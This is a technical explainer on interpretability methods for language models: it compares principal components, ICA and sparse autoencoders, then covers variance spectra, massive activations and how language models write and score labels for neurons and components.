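A feature that is active with strength s on a fraction p of tokens has variance p(1 − p)s². With s = 1, this is 0.25 for a feature active on half of all tokens and about 0.00001 for one active on one token in 100,000. The rare feature would have to be about 158 times as strong to have the same variance. Labelling only the leading components will therefore tend to miss rare features, even those that matter a lot when they occur.

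Shlens writes that PCA assumes large variances indicate important structure, and calls this assumption strong and sometimes incorrect. *The Risk Shadow of Principal Component Analysis* (2026) gives the example of fraud detection, where the concern is how much fraud goes undetected and the relevant directions need not have high variance. *Statistical embedding* (2021) makes a similar point about classification, where several classes can share essentially the same leading components while the information that separates them lies in components with less variance.

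Rarity isn't the only cause of low variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small feed-forward network trained to output two yes-or-no features of its input, an easy, linear one and a highly nonlinear one. The network learned to classify both perfectly on new inputs, using linear readouts from the same layer. In that layer, the linear feature explained over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one about 5%. The top principal components clearly separated inputs by the linear feature but showed no clear effect of the nonlinear one.

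The gap arises partly because the network learns easy features first, and training it on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. It also arises partly because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that are not linearly equivalent, which spreads the relevant variance over more dimensions. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reports the original experiments, found similar biases towards features that were more common in the data. Because the task was controlled, the figures of 50% and 5% are weak evidence of the size of the effect in a language model, but they show that two features with the same role in a model's output can differ tenfold in variance.

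In each feed-forward layer of GPT-2 XL, W_down maps 6,400 numbers to 1,600, so it maps at least 4,800 perpendicular directions in the hidden space to zero. Variation along those directions can't affect the model's predictions, but it counts in full towards the explained variance of the post-activations. PCA on the layer's output avoids this, though it still ranks directions by variance rather than by their effect on later layers.

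### Looking beyond the covariance matrix

PCA uses only the means and covariances of the activations. Two layers with the same covariance matrix therefore have the same components, even if one layer's scores follow a bell curve and the other's are nearly always zero with occasional spikes.

ICA uses that difference. It first whitens the data by dividing each principal component's score by its standard deviation, so that the variance is 1 in every direction. In the two-feature example, this stretches PC2 relative to PC1 until the two features are at right angles. Only a rotation is then needed to recover the features, and ICA finds the one that makes the distributions of the scores as far from a bell curve as possible.

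One measure of this is excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardised scores, minus 3. It is zero for a bell curve and large for a variable that is usually near its average but occasionally far from it. In the example, each feature's strength has an excess kurtosis of 5.1, while the scores on PC1 and PC2 each have 2.6. Mixing n independent features with equal variance divides the excess kurtosis by n, so mixing two halves it. The directions that maximise excess kurtosis therefore recover f₁ and f₂ here.

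Because the features overlap, ICA also needs separate directions for reading and writing a feature. The dot product with (1, −0.75) is 1 for f₁ and 0 for f₂, so it measures f₁'s activity without interference from f₂. Adding f₁ to the activations, however, means adding (1, 0). Liu and Han therefore fit a "reading map" and a "writing map". PCA uses the same direction for both, which is correct only when the features are perpendicular.

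In its standard form, ICA finds no more components than the space has dimensions, and it requires the underlying sources to be independent, which Barez and colleagues doubt is true of a model's features. It also fails on Gaussian data, because whitening removes all the structure and leaves every rotation equally good. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, speculate that Gaussian vectors are the hardest for SAEs too, because they are in some sense the least structured.

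SAEs reward sparsity directly. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained theirs to minimise

‖a − â‖² + α(|c₁| + |c₂| + …)

where the cᵢ are the strengths of the learned directions and α sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. In the two-feature example, f₁ and f₂ reconstruct every activation exactly with an average total strength of 0.20 per token. PC1 and PC2 are equally exact, even without centring, but need 0.26, because a token with one active feature needs both components. The penalty therefore favours the features.

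This preference has limits, because an SAE with room for a third direction can reduce the average to 0.198 by adding one along f₁ + f₂ for the tokens where both features are active. It would then have a separate entry for "court cases from the 1980s", much like the first label for PC1. Sharkey and colleagues discuss such compositions as one sign that sparsity is an imperfect proxy for interpretability. SAEs also minimise squared error, so they may neglect low-variance features too, as *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* points out.

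An SAE's extra directions are also not always usable. When Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on feed-forward layers, many features never activated. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to label, leaving no more usable directions than PCA provides.

### Do heavy tails predict good labels?

Cunningham and colleagues argue that heavy-tailed activations should distinguish sparse features from mixtures of features, because interference from many other active features adds up to something close to a normal distribution. Liu and Han found results consistent with this in the residual streams of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. Random directions had an excess kurtosis near zero and SAE directions had more, although the SAEs were not trained to maximise it.

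The link to labels is weak, however. Cunningham and colleagues correlated the interpretability scores of SAE features from the residual stream with four statistics of the features' activations. They used top-and-random scoring, which tests a label on a mixture of highly activating and random text. The paper's text gives correlations of 0.19 for skew, which measures how lopsided the activations are, and 0.24 for kurtosis, but its table gives 0.20 and 0.15. The discrepancy for kurtosis matters because a correlation of 0.24 would account for about 6% of the variation in scores, and 0.15 for about 2%.

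The same table gives a correlation of 0.02 for variance, so high-variance features were no easier to label than others. This suggests that ranking directions by variance may not help find those that are easy to label, but the result is for SAE features, and principal components might behave differently.

Heavy tails may also make a direction easier to label without making it more real. Liu and Han measured how many tokens of preceding text each ICA component needed before it responded as it did with the full context. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need fewer tokens, and the rank correlations were between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. They suggest that such components often respond to a particular word or short phrase, which is easy to see in the top passages. A component that depends on a whole paragraph could be just as important to the model and still get a worse label.

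### When components do match features

PCA recovers individual features exactly, rather than mixtures of them, if the features are perpendicular and uncorrelated and have different variances. Small departures from perpendicularity or zero correlation have little effect as long as the variances are well separated. For example, if two independent features have a cosine of 0.05 and one has twice the variance of the other, PC1 is within 3 degrees of the stronger one.

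If the same two features have equal variances, the components are again their sum and difference, and PC1 is about 44 degrees from each. Even perpendicular features mix if they have equal variances and any correlation, as the two neurons did in the earlier example with eigenvalues of 3 and 1. PCA can therefore mix neurons that each have a single clear meaning.

PCA can recover a feature that overlaps with others if its variance is large enough compared with theirs. If f₁ in the main example had ten times the variance of f₂, PC1 would be within 3 degrees of f₁, but PC2 would still be 40 degrees from f₂. This suggests that the first few components of a layer are the best candidates for single concepts, provided they are not artefacts of extreme tokens. Later components are more doubtful because they must be perpendicular to all earlier ones.

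Some researchers treat principal components as features. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023) argues that individual neurons carry redundant information and that good features should capture the dependencies between them, as PCA does. It uses PCA on a network's last layer specifically to avoid superposition, so its argument does not directly apply to feed-forward layers in the middle of a language model.

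*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) offers a possible way around superposition. In a small model with 10 hidden dimensions and two sets of 10 correlated features, the features within each set were nearly perpendicular, although the model as a whole was in superposition. If language models do the same, PCA might be justified on text from a single domain, such as legal documents, even though it isn't on a mixed corpus. The features would still need different variances and little correlation within that text. Hope and colleagues' finding that PCA can be robust to violations of linearity and orthogonality offers some further support, though PCA also depends on subtler assumptions.

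The case for PCA is stronger when the goal is to find a subspace. Shlens gives the example of a rider on a Ferris wheel, whose position depends on a single angle. No single component can represent that angle, and if the rider is equally often at every point, the variance is the same in all directions within the plane of the wheel. PCA can still find the plane, and plotting the scores on two components would reveal the circle. A label for the plane could therefore be accurate, even though separate labels for the two components would be misleading. SAEs are less suited to this case because, as Sharkey and colleagues note, they break activations into single directions and leave the geometry between them unexplained.

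*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), a case study outside language modelling, tested whether a network relies on such a subspace. It set all but the first k components of the activations to zero, ran the remaining layers, and found that the leading components preserved most of the network's performance. This is evidence that the network relies on the subspace, but not that the individual components are meaningful, because any other axes spanning the same subspace would have given the same result. The paper also warns that PCA can produce wave-like components from data that contain no oscillation, so a regular pattern in the scores may not be something the model represents.

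## How variance is spread in feed-forward layers

The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix determine how much of a layer's variance the first few components account for, and how many components someone would have to label to cover most of it.

### Counting directions

The participation ratio (PR) turns a list of eigenvalues into an effective number of dimensions:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

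The participation ratio is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It equals 1 if one component has all the variance, and D if all D components have the same variance. For eigenvalues of 3 and 1, it is 4²/(9 + 1) = 1.6 out of a possible 2.

Spectral entropy is −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …), where pᵢ is component i's share of the variance. It ranges from 0 to ln D. Raising e to this entropy gives the effective rank, a second measure of the effective number of dimensions. For eigenvalues of 3 and 1, the effective rank is about 1.75.

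These two numbers can differ widely, because squaring the eigenvalues makes the participation ratio depend mainly on the largest ones. Suppose one component has half the variance and 1,000 others share the rest equally. The participation ratio is then about 4 and the effective rank about 63, but it takes 801 components to cover 90% of the variance.

The participation ratio (PR) still limits PC1's share of the variance. The components' squared shares add up to 1/PR, so PC1's share must lie between 1/PR and 1/√PR. For eigenvalues of 3 and 1, PC1's share is 75%, and the limits are 62.5% and 79%. The PR also limits how few components can cover a share s of the variance: at least s² × PR, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

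### Before and after the nonlinearity

Jha and Reagen made the most detailed measurements of feed-forward layers. Their main model follows the GPT-2 design, with 125 million parameters and 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, and was trained on 2.1 billion tokens of Python code. They also trained LLaMA-style models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on web text. They computed the pre-activation and post-activation eigenvalues on the same tokens, so differences between the two can't come from sampling.

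Most of the pre-activation variance lay in a few leading directions, and the nonlinearity spread it over many more. This happened with both GELU and ReLU, with several optimisers, and in an image model that has no attention. In the main GPT-2 model, the post-activations of the median layer had a participation ratio of 1,002, about a third of the maximum. The pre-activations are limited to 768 dimensions, so their participation ratio cannot exceed 768.

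Jha and Reagen describe this as "reinjecting" variance into underused directions, and suggest that it helps to disentangle features. The eigenvalues don't establish that it does. The post-activation vector is a function of the pre-activation vector, so it can't contain new information, yet the participation ratio can still rise. In the earlier example of two ReLU neurons with pre-activations u and −u, it rises from 1 to 1.6.

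A participation ratio of 1,002 means that PC1 accounts for at most 3.2% of the variance, and that it takes at least 251 components to cover half the variance and at least 812 to cover 90%. A few dozen labels for post-activation components would therefore describe only a small part of what varies in such a layer. The same number of labels would cover much more of the pre-activation variance, and the leading components should be more repeatable there, since their eigenvalues tend to be further apart. However, pre-activation components describe the layer's linear response to its input, before the nonlinearity is applied.

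This trade-off depends on how the model was built and trained, so computing both sets of eigenvalues helps in choosing a site. GPT-2 and most current models normalise the residual stream before passing it to each feed-forward layer. When Jha and Reagen moved the normalisation to after each layer's addition, the median post-activation participation ratio fell from 1,002 to 240. When they removed normalisation altogether, GELU barely changed the eigenvalues in the first six layers, while ReLU multiplied the participation ratio by 20 to 300 in the first two. Pre-activation variance in the early layers collapsed into a few directions with the AdamW optimiser but stayed widely spread with Muon. Pre-activation PCA would therefore not give a short list of components in those layers with Muon.

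### Wider layers

Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, tested whether wider layers use more directions. They trained LLaMA-style models of three sizes on web text, giving each size eight feed-forward widths, from 1 to 8 times the width of the residual stream, and measured only post-activations. They fitted power laws, in which the number of directions is proportional to the width raised to some exponent. Doubling the width doubles the number of directions if the exponent is 1, but increases it by only 41% if the exponent is 0.5.

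| Parameters | Exponent for effective rank | Exponent for participation ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 million | 0.88 ± 0.49 | 0.45 ± 0.78 |
| 130 million | 1.07 ± 0.29 | 0.60 ± 0.41 |
| 250 million | 0.87 ± 0.35 | 0.41 ± 0.67 |

They conclude that widening a layer mostly adds low-variance directions, while the number of dominant directions saturates early. The evidence for saturation is weak. All three intervals for how the participation ratio scales with width include 1 (proportional growth), and two also include 0 (no growth). In the largest model, the participation ratio fluctuated as the layers got wider, going from 20 to 65, 26, 29, 59, 23, 66 and 80.

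The same two researchers later trained GPT-2 models that behave quite differently. Both models compared here have a 768-dimensional residual stream, and the figures are medians across layers.

| Neurons per layer | GPT-2, 125M: participation ratio | LLaMA-style, 130M: participation ratio | LLaMA-style, 130M: effective rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 768 | 292 | 14 | 135 |
| 1,536 | 573 | 30 | 442 |
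| 3,072 | 1,002 | 25 | 582 |
| 6,144 | 1,822 | 53 | 1,257 |

In GPT-2, making the layer eight times as wide raised the participation ratio 6.2-fold, so the ratio grew roughly as width to the power 0.88. Feed-forward layers therefore don't always saturate early. At 3,072 neurons, the two models' participation ratios differ by a factor of 40. The GPT-2 design alone can't explain this difference, because the GPT-2 models in the 2025 study had participation ratios of only about 1% of the layer's width. Gating and the training text are both plausible causes, but neither paper isolates their effects.

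In a LLaMA-style layer with a participation ratio of 25, PC1 has between 4% and 20% of the variance, so its label matters more than in the GPT-2 model. Jha and Reagen also estimate that the kth eigenvalue in LLaMA-style models falls roughly as k^(−α), with α between 1.1 and 1.3. If a layer of 3,072 neurons followed this law exactly with α = 1.2, PC1 would have 22% of the variance and the first 307 components would have 87%. But the layer's effective rank would be about 100, far below the 582 they measured at that width. Real layers probably have more variance in their later components than the law implies, so 307 labels would cover less than 87%.

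Many of those later components may not be worth labelling separately, because sampling error mixes them with their nearest neighbours. Under the same law, with a million tokens, the formula given earlier puts this mixing at about 5 degrees for component 100 and nearly 50 degrees for component 1,000.

### Massive activations

A few tokens can dominate all of these statistics. Massive activations are extremely large values that appear in a few coordinates of the residual stream on particular tokens, often the first token of a text or a delimiter such as a full stop. Attention heads tend to attend heavily to these tokens, a pattern called an attention sink.

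Suppose 99% of tokens lie at a typical distance of 1 from their average, in many different directions, and the other 1% lie 50 away from it, all in the same direction. The variance along that direction is about 0.01 × 0.99 × 50², or 24.8, compared with about 1 for everything else. PC1 then has about 96% of the variance but hardly distinguishes the 99% of tokens from one another. An explainer shown its top passages could accurately label it "the first token of a passage" without describing how the model represents the text.

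The assumption that these tokens share a direction is realistic. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that, after the layer where massive activations arise, the first token's vector points in almost the same direction whatever the input.

Delisle and Tan measured the effect in the residual stream after the middle block of ten models, where PC1 accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, PC1's share was 10% after the first block, 59% after the third and 93% after the fourth. In three untrained copies of the model, PC1 never accounted for more than about 5%, so its dominance comes from training.

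PC1's share also depends on which tokens researchers include and how long their passages are. Leaving out the first position cuts the share from 96.7% to 3.9% in GPT-2, about the same effect as in Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-160M, the share was 88% when Delisle and Tan used passages of 128 tokens and 67% when they used passages of 512, where first tokens make up a smaller fraction of the data. In Gemma-2-2B, omitting the first position only lowered the share from 77% to 67%, but omitting all special tokens as well lowered it to 15%.

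All these figures are for the residual stream, but massive activations usually begin in feed-forward layers. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces those in LLaMA-3.2-1B to the feed-forward layer of the second block, after which the residual stream carries them until the late blocks. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) finds similar spikes in ungated layers and traces them to W_up. Massive activations don't seem to require a particular feed-forward design, since *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports them even in models that replace the usual feed-forward layer with a single linear map or extra attention, though the spikes there are much smaller.

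PCA on the output of the layer that creates the massive activations is therefore likely to return them as PC1, and PCA on that layer's hidden vector probably would too. Other feed-forward layers may not have this problem, because their input is usually normalised first. *Mitigating Quantization Errors Due to Activation Spikes in GLU-Based LLMs* (2024) points out that, as a result, the scale of outliers in the residual stream doesn't reflect the scale of activations inside the block. Delisle and Tan found that at the end of Pythia-160M, PC1 had 64% of the variance before the final normalisation and 6% after it.

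Jha and Reagen's GPT-2 results fit this account. Massive activations can't be dominating a layer where PC1 accounts for at most 3.2% of the variance, though they may dominate other layers.

### What 64 components leave out

Delisle and Tan also tested how well PCA reconstructs the activations once PC1 is set aside, again in the middle-layer residual stream. They compared three methods, each with 64 coefficients per token:

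- Fixed PCA uses the 64 components after PC1 for every token.
- Adaptive PCA picks, for each token, the 64 components with the largest squared scores.
- The SAE picks up to 64 features for each token from a list four times as long as the activation vector.

The table gives the share of the variance outside PC1 that each method failed to explain.

| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
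| GPT-2 | 0.545 | 0.362 | 0.141 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.660 | 0.528 | 0.229 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.247 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.595 | 0.472 | 0.316 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.523 | 0.426 | 0.207 |

PCA is optimal only among methods that use the same 64 directions for every token, so the SAE's lead over fixed PCA doesn't contradict this. Choosing PCA components separately for each token closes 45% of the gap in GPT-2 and 24% in Llama-3.1-8B. The rest could come from the SAE having better directions or having more to choose from, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

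Labelling PC1 and the next 64 components of GPT-2's residual stream would thus leave more than half of the variance outside PC1 undescribed. The post-activations of a feed-forward layer can be even harder to cover. By the Cauchy–Schwarz limit, 64 components can explain at most 25% of the variance in a layer with a participation ratio of 1,002. The comparison is rough because Delisle and Tan used the public GPT-2 and encyclopedia text, while Jha and Reagen's model was trained on Python code.

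An SAE can explain nearly all of the total variance and still miss much of the variance outside PC1. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

### Variance, meaning and use

Eigenvalues don't show what a component responds to. Rotating every activation vector in the same way would change all the components but leave the participation ratio and the entropy unchanged. The participation ratio also doesn't count concepts, since it is 2 both for the three equally strong features spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane and for the rider on the Ferris wheel, whose position depends on a single angle.

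A higher participation ratio doesn't necessarily mean a better model. Jha and Reagen found that the ratio usually rises as the loss falls during training. But among their models without the usual normalisation, one way of constraining the feed-forward weights gave a ratio above 600 and another gave about 200, and the model with the lower ratio predicted text better.

Explained variance is also a poor guide to how much of an activation is needed for good predictions. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) kept only the leading principal components of GPT-2's residual stream in blocks 3 to 8 and measured perplexity (the exponential of the average loss; lower is better). The intact model had a perplexity of 47.

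| Components kept, of 768 | Variance kept | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |

Massive activations probably explain much of this. If the first token accounts for most of the variance in GPT-2, as Delisle and Tan's figures indicate, then eight components can keep 95% of the variance while losing most of what distinguishes ordinary tokens. The experiment is better evidence that explained variance is a poor measure of coverage than that high-variance directions are unimportant.

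Salfati's proposed explanation, that importance is spread broadly across directions, is less convincing. Salfati defines a direction's importance as its variance times the model's sensitivity to it, but measured roughly equal sensitivity in all 768 directions. Under that definition, importance would be about as concentrated as variance.

The model can also depend heavily on a component that has little to do with the content of the text. When Delisle and Tan replaced each token's score on PC1 of GPT-2's residual stream with the overall average, the loss rose from 3.93 to 4.73. When they used the average for the token's position instead, the loss stayed at 3.93, so almost all the information GPT-2 uses from PC1 depends on position. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the overall average raised the loss from 2.58 to 8.44 and the positional average raised it to 4.44, so PC1 in that model also carries information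 that position alone doesn't determine.

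## How a language model writes and scores a label

Researchers first used ChatGPT and GPT-4 to label single neurons in the spring of 2023. They then applied the procedure to components with few changes, although components differ from neurons in ways that affect both the label and its score.

*AutoInterpret*, an early version that Cunningham and Wagner developed at a hackathon, used gpt-3.5-turbo to propose hypotheses about what neurons in GPT-2 Large respond to. Each hypothesis was a yes/no condition on the recent text, like "the text mentions a price". The program measured how well the answers correlated with the neuron's activation, then repeated the process to look for a better hypothesis. It found a meaningful correlation for only a few percent of the neurons they tried.

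### Explain, simulate, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) published OpenAI's version that May in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Cammarata had the idea of using GPT-4 to explain neurons. GPT-4 was both the explainer and the simulator. As explainer, it received the excerpts on which a neuron was most active, with one token per line and its activation beside it. The label's score was the correlation between the simulated and real activations on other excerpts.

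Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) report in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* that GPT-4 was given the top five of 60,000 random excerpts, each 64 tokens long.

Activations in the prompts are whole numbers from 0 to 10, where 10 is the neuron's maximum. The simulator is a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the predicted activation can be the average of the numbers 0 to 10, weighted by their probabilities. If the simulator gives 70% to "10" and 30% to "8", the predicted activation is 9.4.

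Bills and colleagues also found a way to get all the predictions for an excerpt in a single run of the simulator. They give it a list of the excerpt's tokens with the word "unknown" in place of each activation, then read off the probabilities it gave to "0", "1" and so on at each "unknown". This requires access to the model's probabilities for text in the prompt. OpenAI didn't offer that access for GPT-4, so outside researchers who copied the method had to use a version of GPT-3.5 as the simulator.

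The correlation is a substitute for a more demanding test, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, describe as the gold standard. That test replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL runs, and measures how much the model's predictions change:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the neuron's average activation)

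The ablation score is 1 if replacing the real activations with the simulated ones leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and 0 if the simulated activations do no better than a constant. The score takes a lot of computation. Bills and colleagues found that correlation tracked it reasonably well and mostly used correlation instead.

Most of the labels were poor, with an average score of 0.151 according to *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). In its announcement, OpenAI counted just over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, or about one in 300, and described most of those as not very interesting. GPT-4's labels were worse than human ones, though probably not by much, since Cunningham and colleagues summarise the same results as showing that GPT-4 came very close to the average human label. Scores fell sharply as the subject model got larger, possibly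 because neurons in later layers are harder to explain. They rose slowly as the explainer model became more capable.

OpenAI got better scores by having GPT-4 propose counterexamples to its own label, checking the neuron's activations on them, and revising the label. Some problems are harder to fix this way. The label describes a correlation in a particular body of text, so even a high-scoring label could fail on other kinds of text. GPT-4 also sometimes missed patterns that depend on the previous or next token instead of the current one.

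Bills and colleagues then asked whether some weighted combinations of neurons are easier to label than single neurons. They started from a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 label it and simulate its activations, and then adjusted the direction so that its real activations correlated better with the fixed simulated ones. After repeating this several times, they reached an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in that layer. Layer 10 therefore contains directions with good labels, but part of the high score comes from fitting each direction to its label. PCA computes its directions without using labels, so there is no particular reason to expect it to find the same ones.

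### Working out a score

Suppose a direction's real activations on five tokens are (0, 0, 8, 0, 6), with the 8 on a dollar sign and the 6 on a euro sign. The explainer has seen mostly American financial text, so it writes the label "dollar sign". From that label, the simulator predicts (0, 0, 10, 0, 0).

The correlation compares deviations from the average. The real activations average 2.8, and their squared deviations add up to 60.8. The predictions average 2, with squared deviations adding up to 80. Multiplying each real deviation by the matching predicted one and adding the products gives 52, so the score is

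52 / √(60.8 × 80) = 0.75

With the label "currency symbols", the simulator predicts (0, 0, 10, 0, 10), and the score rises to

84 / √(60.8 × 120) = 0.98

The second label omits that the direction responds more strongly to dollars than to euros, but this lowers its score by only 0.02. Correlation also ignores scale, so predicting 1 instead of 10 for both symbols would give the same 0.98. The score depends much more on predicting which tokens are active than on predicting how active they are, so yes/no hypotheses like those from the hackathon can score nearly as well as graded ones.

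Some labels are too narrow in this way. In an early test on Pythia-70M, GPT-4 described one SAE feature from a feed-forward layer as responding to the dollar sign, a label that scored 0.38. But in one of the feature's top passages, its activation was 5.5 on a pound sign, 4.9 on a dollar sign and 3.7 on a euro sign.

The choice of scoring text can matter as much as the label. Most directions are strongly active on very few tokens, so a small random sample may contain none of those tokens. Top-and-random scoring avoids this by mixing highly activating text with random text, but it can give a high score to a label that only distinguishes the two kinds of text. Suppose a direction's activations are (5, 9, 6, 8) in a passage full of numbers and (0, 2, 1, 1) in a random passage. With the label "numerical text", a simulator might predict 10 for every token in the first passage and 0 for every token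 in the second. The score is 0.93, even though the label doesn't help predict which tokens in the first passage have the higher activations.

A component whose score stays high throughout a passage can easily benefit from this. The correlation is also worth computing on the top passages alone, to see whether the label explains any of the variation inside them.

### The version used for principal components

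Cunningham and colleagues used a variant of OpenAI's protocol to compare principal components with SAE features, individual coordinates and random directions, mainly in the residual streams of small Pythia models. For each direction, they did the following:

1. Take one 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Compute the direction's activation on every token, and rescale the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
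2. Keep the 20 fragments with the highest activations, and show five of them to GPT-4 with the rescaled activations. GPT-4 writes the label.
3. Give the label to GPT-3.5, along with five other top fragments and five random ones. GPT-3.5 predicts the activation on each token.
4. Compute the correlation between predicted and real activations over all ten fragments.

Taking only one fragment per line stops a single document from supplying several of the top 20. Cunningham and colleagues skipped any direction whose activations varied within fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments.

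The published labels for five SAE features from an early point in the residual stream vary in score. A label about the letter W and words that begin with it scored 0.55. "Legal terms and court case references" sounds equally sensible but scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

Ten fragments contain only 640 tokens. If those tokens were independent, a score near zero would have a standard error of about 0.04. Tokens from the same fragment are far from independent, so the actual error is likely larger. One component's score from this procedure is therefore a rough estimate, though averages over many directions can still be informative.

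It is less clear how Cunningham and colleagues treated negative scores. They state that they replaced negative activations with zeros for random directions and for the residual stream's own coordinates, but they don't mention components in that sentence. Elsewhere they describe a PCA direction as active on one side of a plane through the origin, which suggests that they treated components the same way. If so, they showed GPT-4 only one end of each component, and which end was arbitrary.

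A score of zero before centring is also a questionable boundary for counting a component as active. A component whose uncentred scores have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 would count as active on practically every token. Subtracting the mean first, as in the definition of a component score, puts the boundary at the component's average score.

### Both ends and the middle

A component can take strongly positive or strongly negative values, as can a neuron in a gated layer. Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce labelled these two ends separately for gated neurons. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, and collected the passages with the most positive and the most negative activations for each neuron. For one neuron, which they summarise as a west/east coast neuron, the negative set was about places in the Pacific Northwest, such as Portland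 and Puget Sound, and the positive set included words like "Eastern" and "east coast".

Labelling the positive and negative ends of a component separately allows a fairer score. Suppose the direction in the currency example is a component with values (0, 0, 8, −7, 6) on the five tokens, where the −7 is on a percent sign. "Currency symbols" now scores 0.87 instead of 0.98 because the simulator can't predict values below 0, although the label describes the positive end just as well.

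There are two ways to deal with this:

- Replacing the −7 with 0 brings the score back to 0.98, but only by ignoring the percent sign.
- Simulating a second label, "percent signs", and subtracting its predictions from those of the first gives (0, 0, 10, −10, 10), which scores 0.99 against the real values.

The second method gives the whole component one score. Scoring each end separately is still useful because sometimes only one end has a clear meaning. Two studies that handle negative scores differently can rate the same label very differently, as with "legal text" and PC2 in the earlier two-feature example.

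OpenAI also instructs the simulator to predict mostly zeros, which suits a sparse neuron or SAE feature. A component's scores average zero, but few need to be close to zero, and many tokens may have moderate scores that a label should explain.

Those moderate scores are the reason to show the explainer more than the passages with the highest activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of choosing examples for more than 500 SAE features. Labels based on the top passages were concise and specific, but they failed on text where the feature was only weakly active. Labels based on the whole range of activations covered more of that text, but were sometimes too broad to be informative.

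The problem can be worse for components. In the two-feature example, the top passages alone led to the misleading label "court cases from the 1980s" for PC1. Suppose the explainer were instead given 40 tokens drawn at random from all those with a positive score. On average, about 19 would come from legal text only, 19 from references to the 1980s only, and 2 from text with both. The explainer would have a good chance of identifying that the component responds to either feature.

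Real components also have many tokens with scores just above zero, and these tokens may have nothing in common. Sampling from several bands in the upper part of the range and several at the lower end is probably a better compromise than sampling the whole range evenly.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is slow because the simulator must make a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues introduced cheaper tests that ask simpler questions.

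In detection scoring, a model reads the label and five passages and decides which passages activate the direction, without having to find the responsible token. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked, and the model decides whether they are the ones that activate the direction. If the label is "currency symbols", the model should accept a passage with the dollar sign marked and reject one with a nearby verb marked. Both scores are based on how often the model is right.

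A label can do well on one test and badly on the other. If a direction responds to commas in legal text, the label "commas" will often pass the fuzzing test but do much worse on detection, because most passages contain a comma whether or not they are legal text. Fuzzing correlates best with simulation, and it agreed best with human ratings.

Paulo and colleagues estimated what it would cost to score labels for 100,000 SAE features, using 100 passages for each:

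| Method | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | $219,100 |

A hidden layer of GPT-2 XL has up to 6,400 components, so labelling both ends of each would take up to 12,800 labels. At the Llama prices, detection would cost about $75 and token-by-token simulation about $2,400. Both are affordable for one layer. The 100 passages are ten times as many as Cunningham and colleagues used.

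*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) puts the overall saving from this pipeline at about 150-fold. EleutherAI, the research group that built the pipeline, similarly estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. Part of this saving comes from the cheaper model, since EleutherAI's estimate with Claude 3.5 Sonnet is $8,500, a saving of about 24-fold.

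Detection and fuzzing need a rule for when a direction counts as active. SAE features have a natural one, since they are exactly zero on nearly all text. Components don't, and the choice of threshold can decide the result. Take PC1 in the two-feature example again, with the label "court cases from the 1980s", and test it on equal numbers of active and inactive tokens:

- If "active" means the top 1% of scores, the label is right every time.
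- If "active" means any positive score, which covers 19% of tokens, the label picks out only 1 in 19 of the active ones. It is right about 53% of the time, little better than guessing.

A component's detection score is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold. Reporting the score at several thresholds would show how far down the activation range the label remains accurate.

Atkinson and Feucht describe a 2023 method, Summarize and Score, that needs no threshold. A language model writes new text to fit the label, and the score is the direction's average activation on that text minus its average on unrelated text, measured in standard deviations. The method works for anything that assigns a number to a piece of text, so it can handle signed scores. Text written to fit a good label for the negative end of a component should have a strongly negative score. In tests on artificial functions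 with known descriptions, the method recovered the right description 88% of the time. However, it can't easily detect a label that is too narrow, because text written to fit "dollar sign" will activate a direction for all currency symbols.

### Many guesses and a trained explainer

A single request can easily produce a bad label. Choi and colleagues show five labels that GPT-4o-mini wrote for the positive end of one Llama neuron. Four were vague or wrong, with scores from 0.01 to 0.28. The fifth, which listed word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", scored 0.86. The average was 0.25, so a researcher who asked for one label might have concluded that the neuron had no clear meaning.

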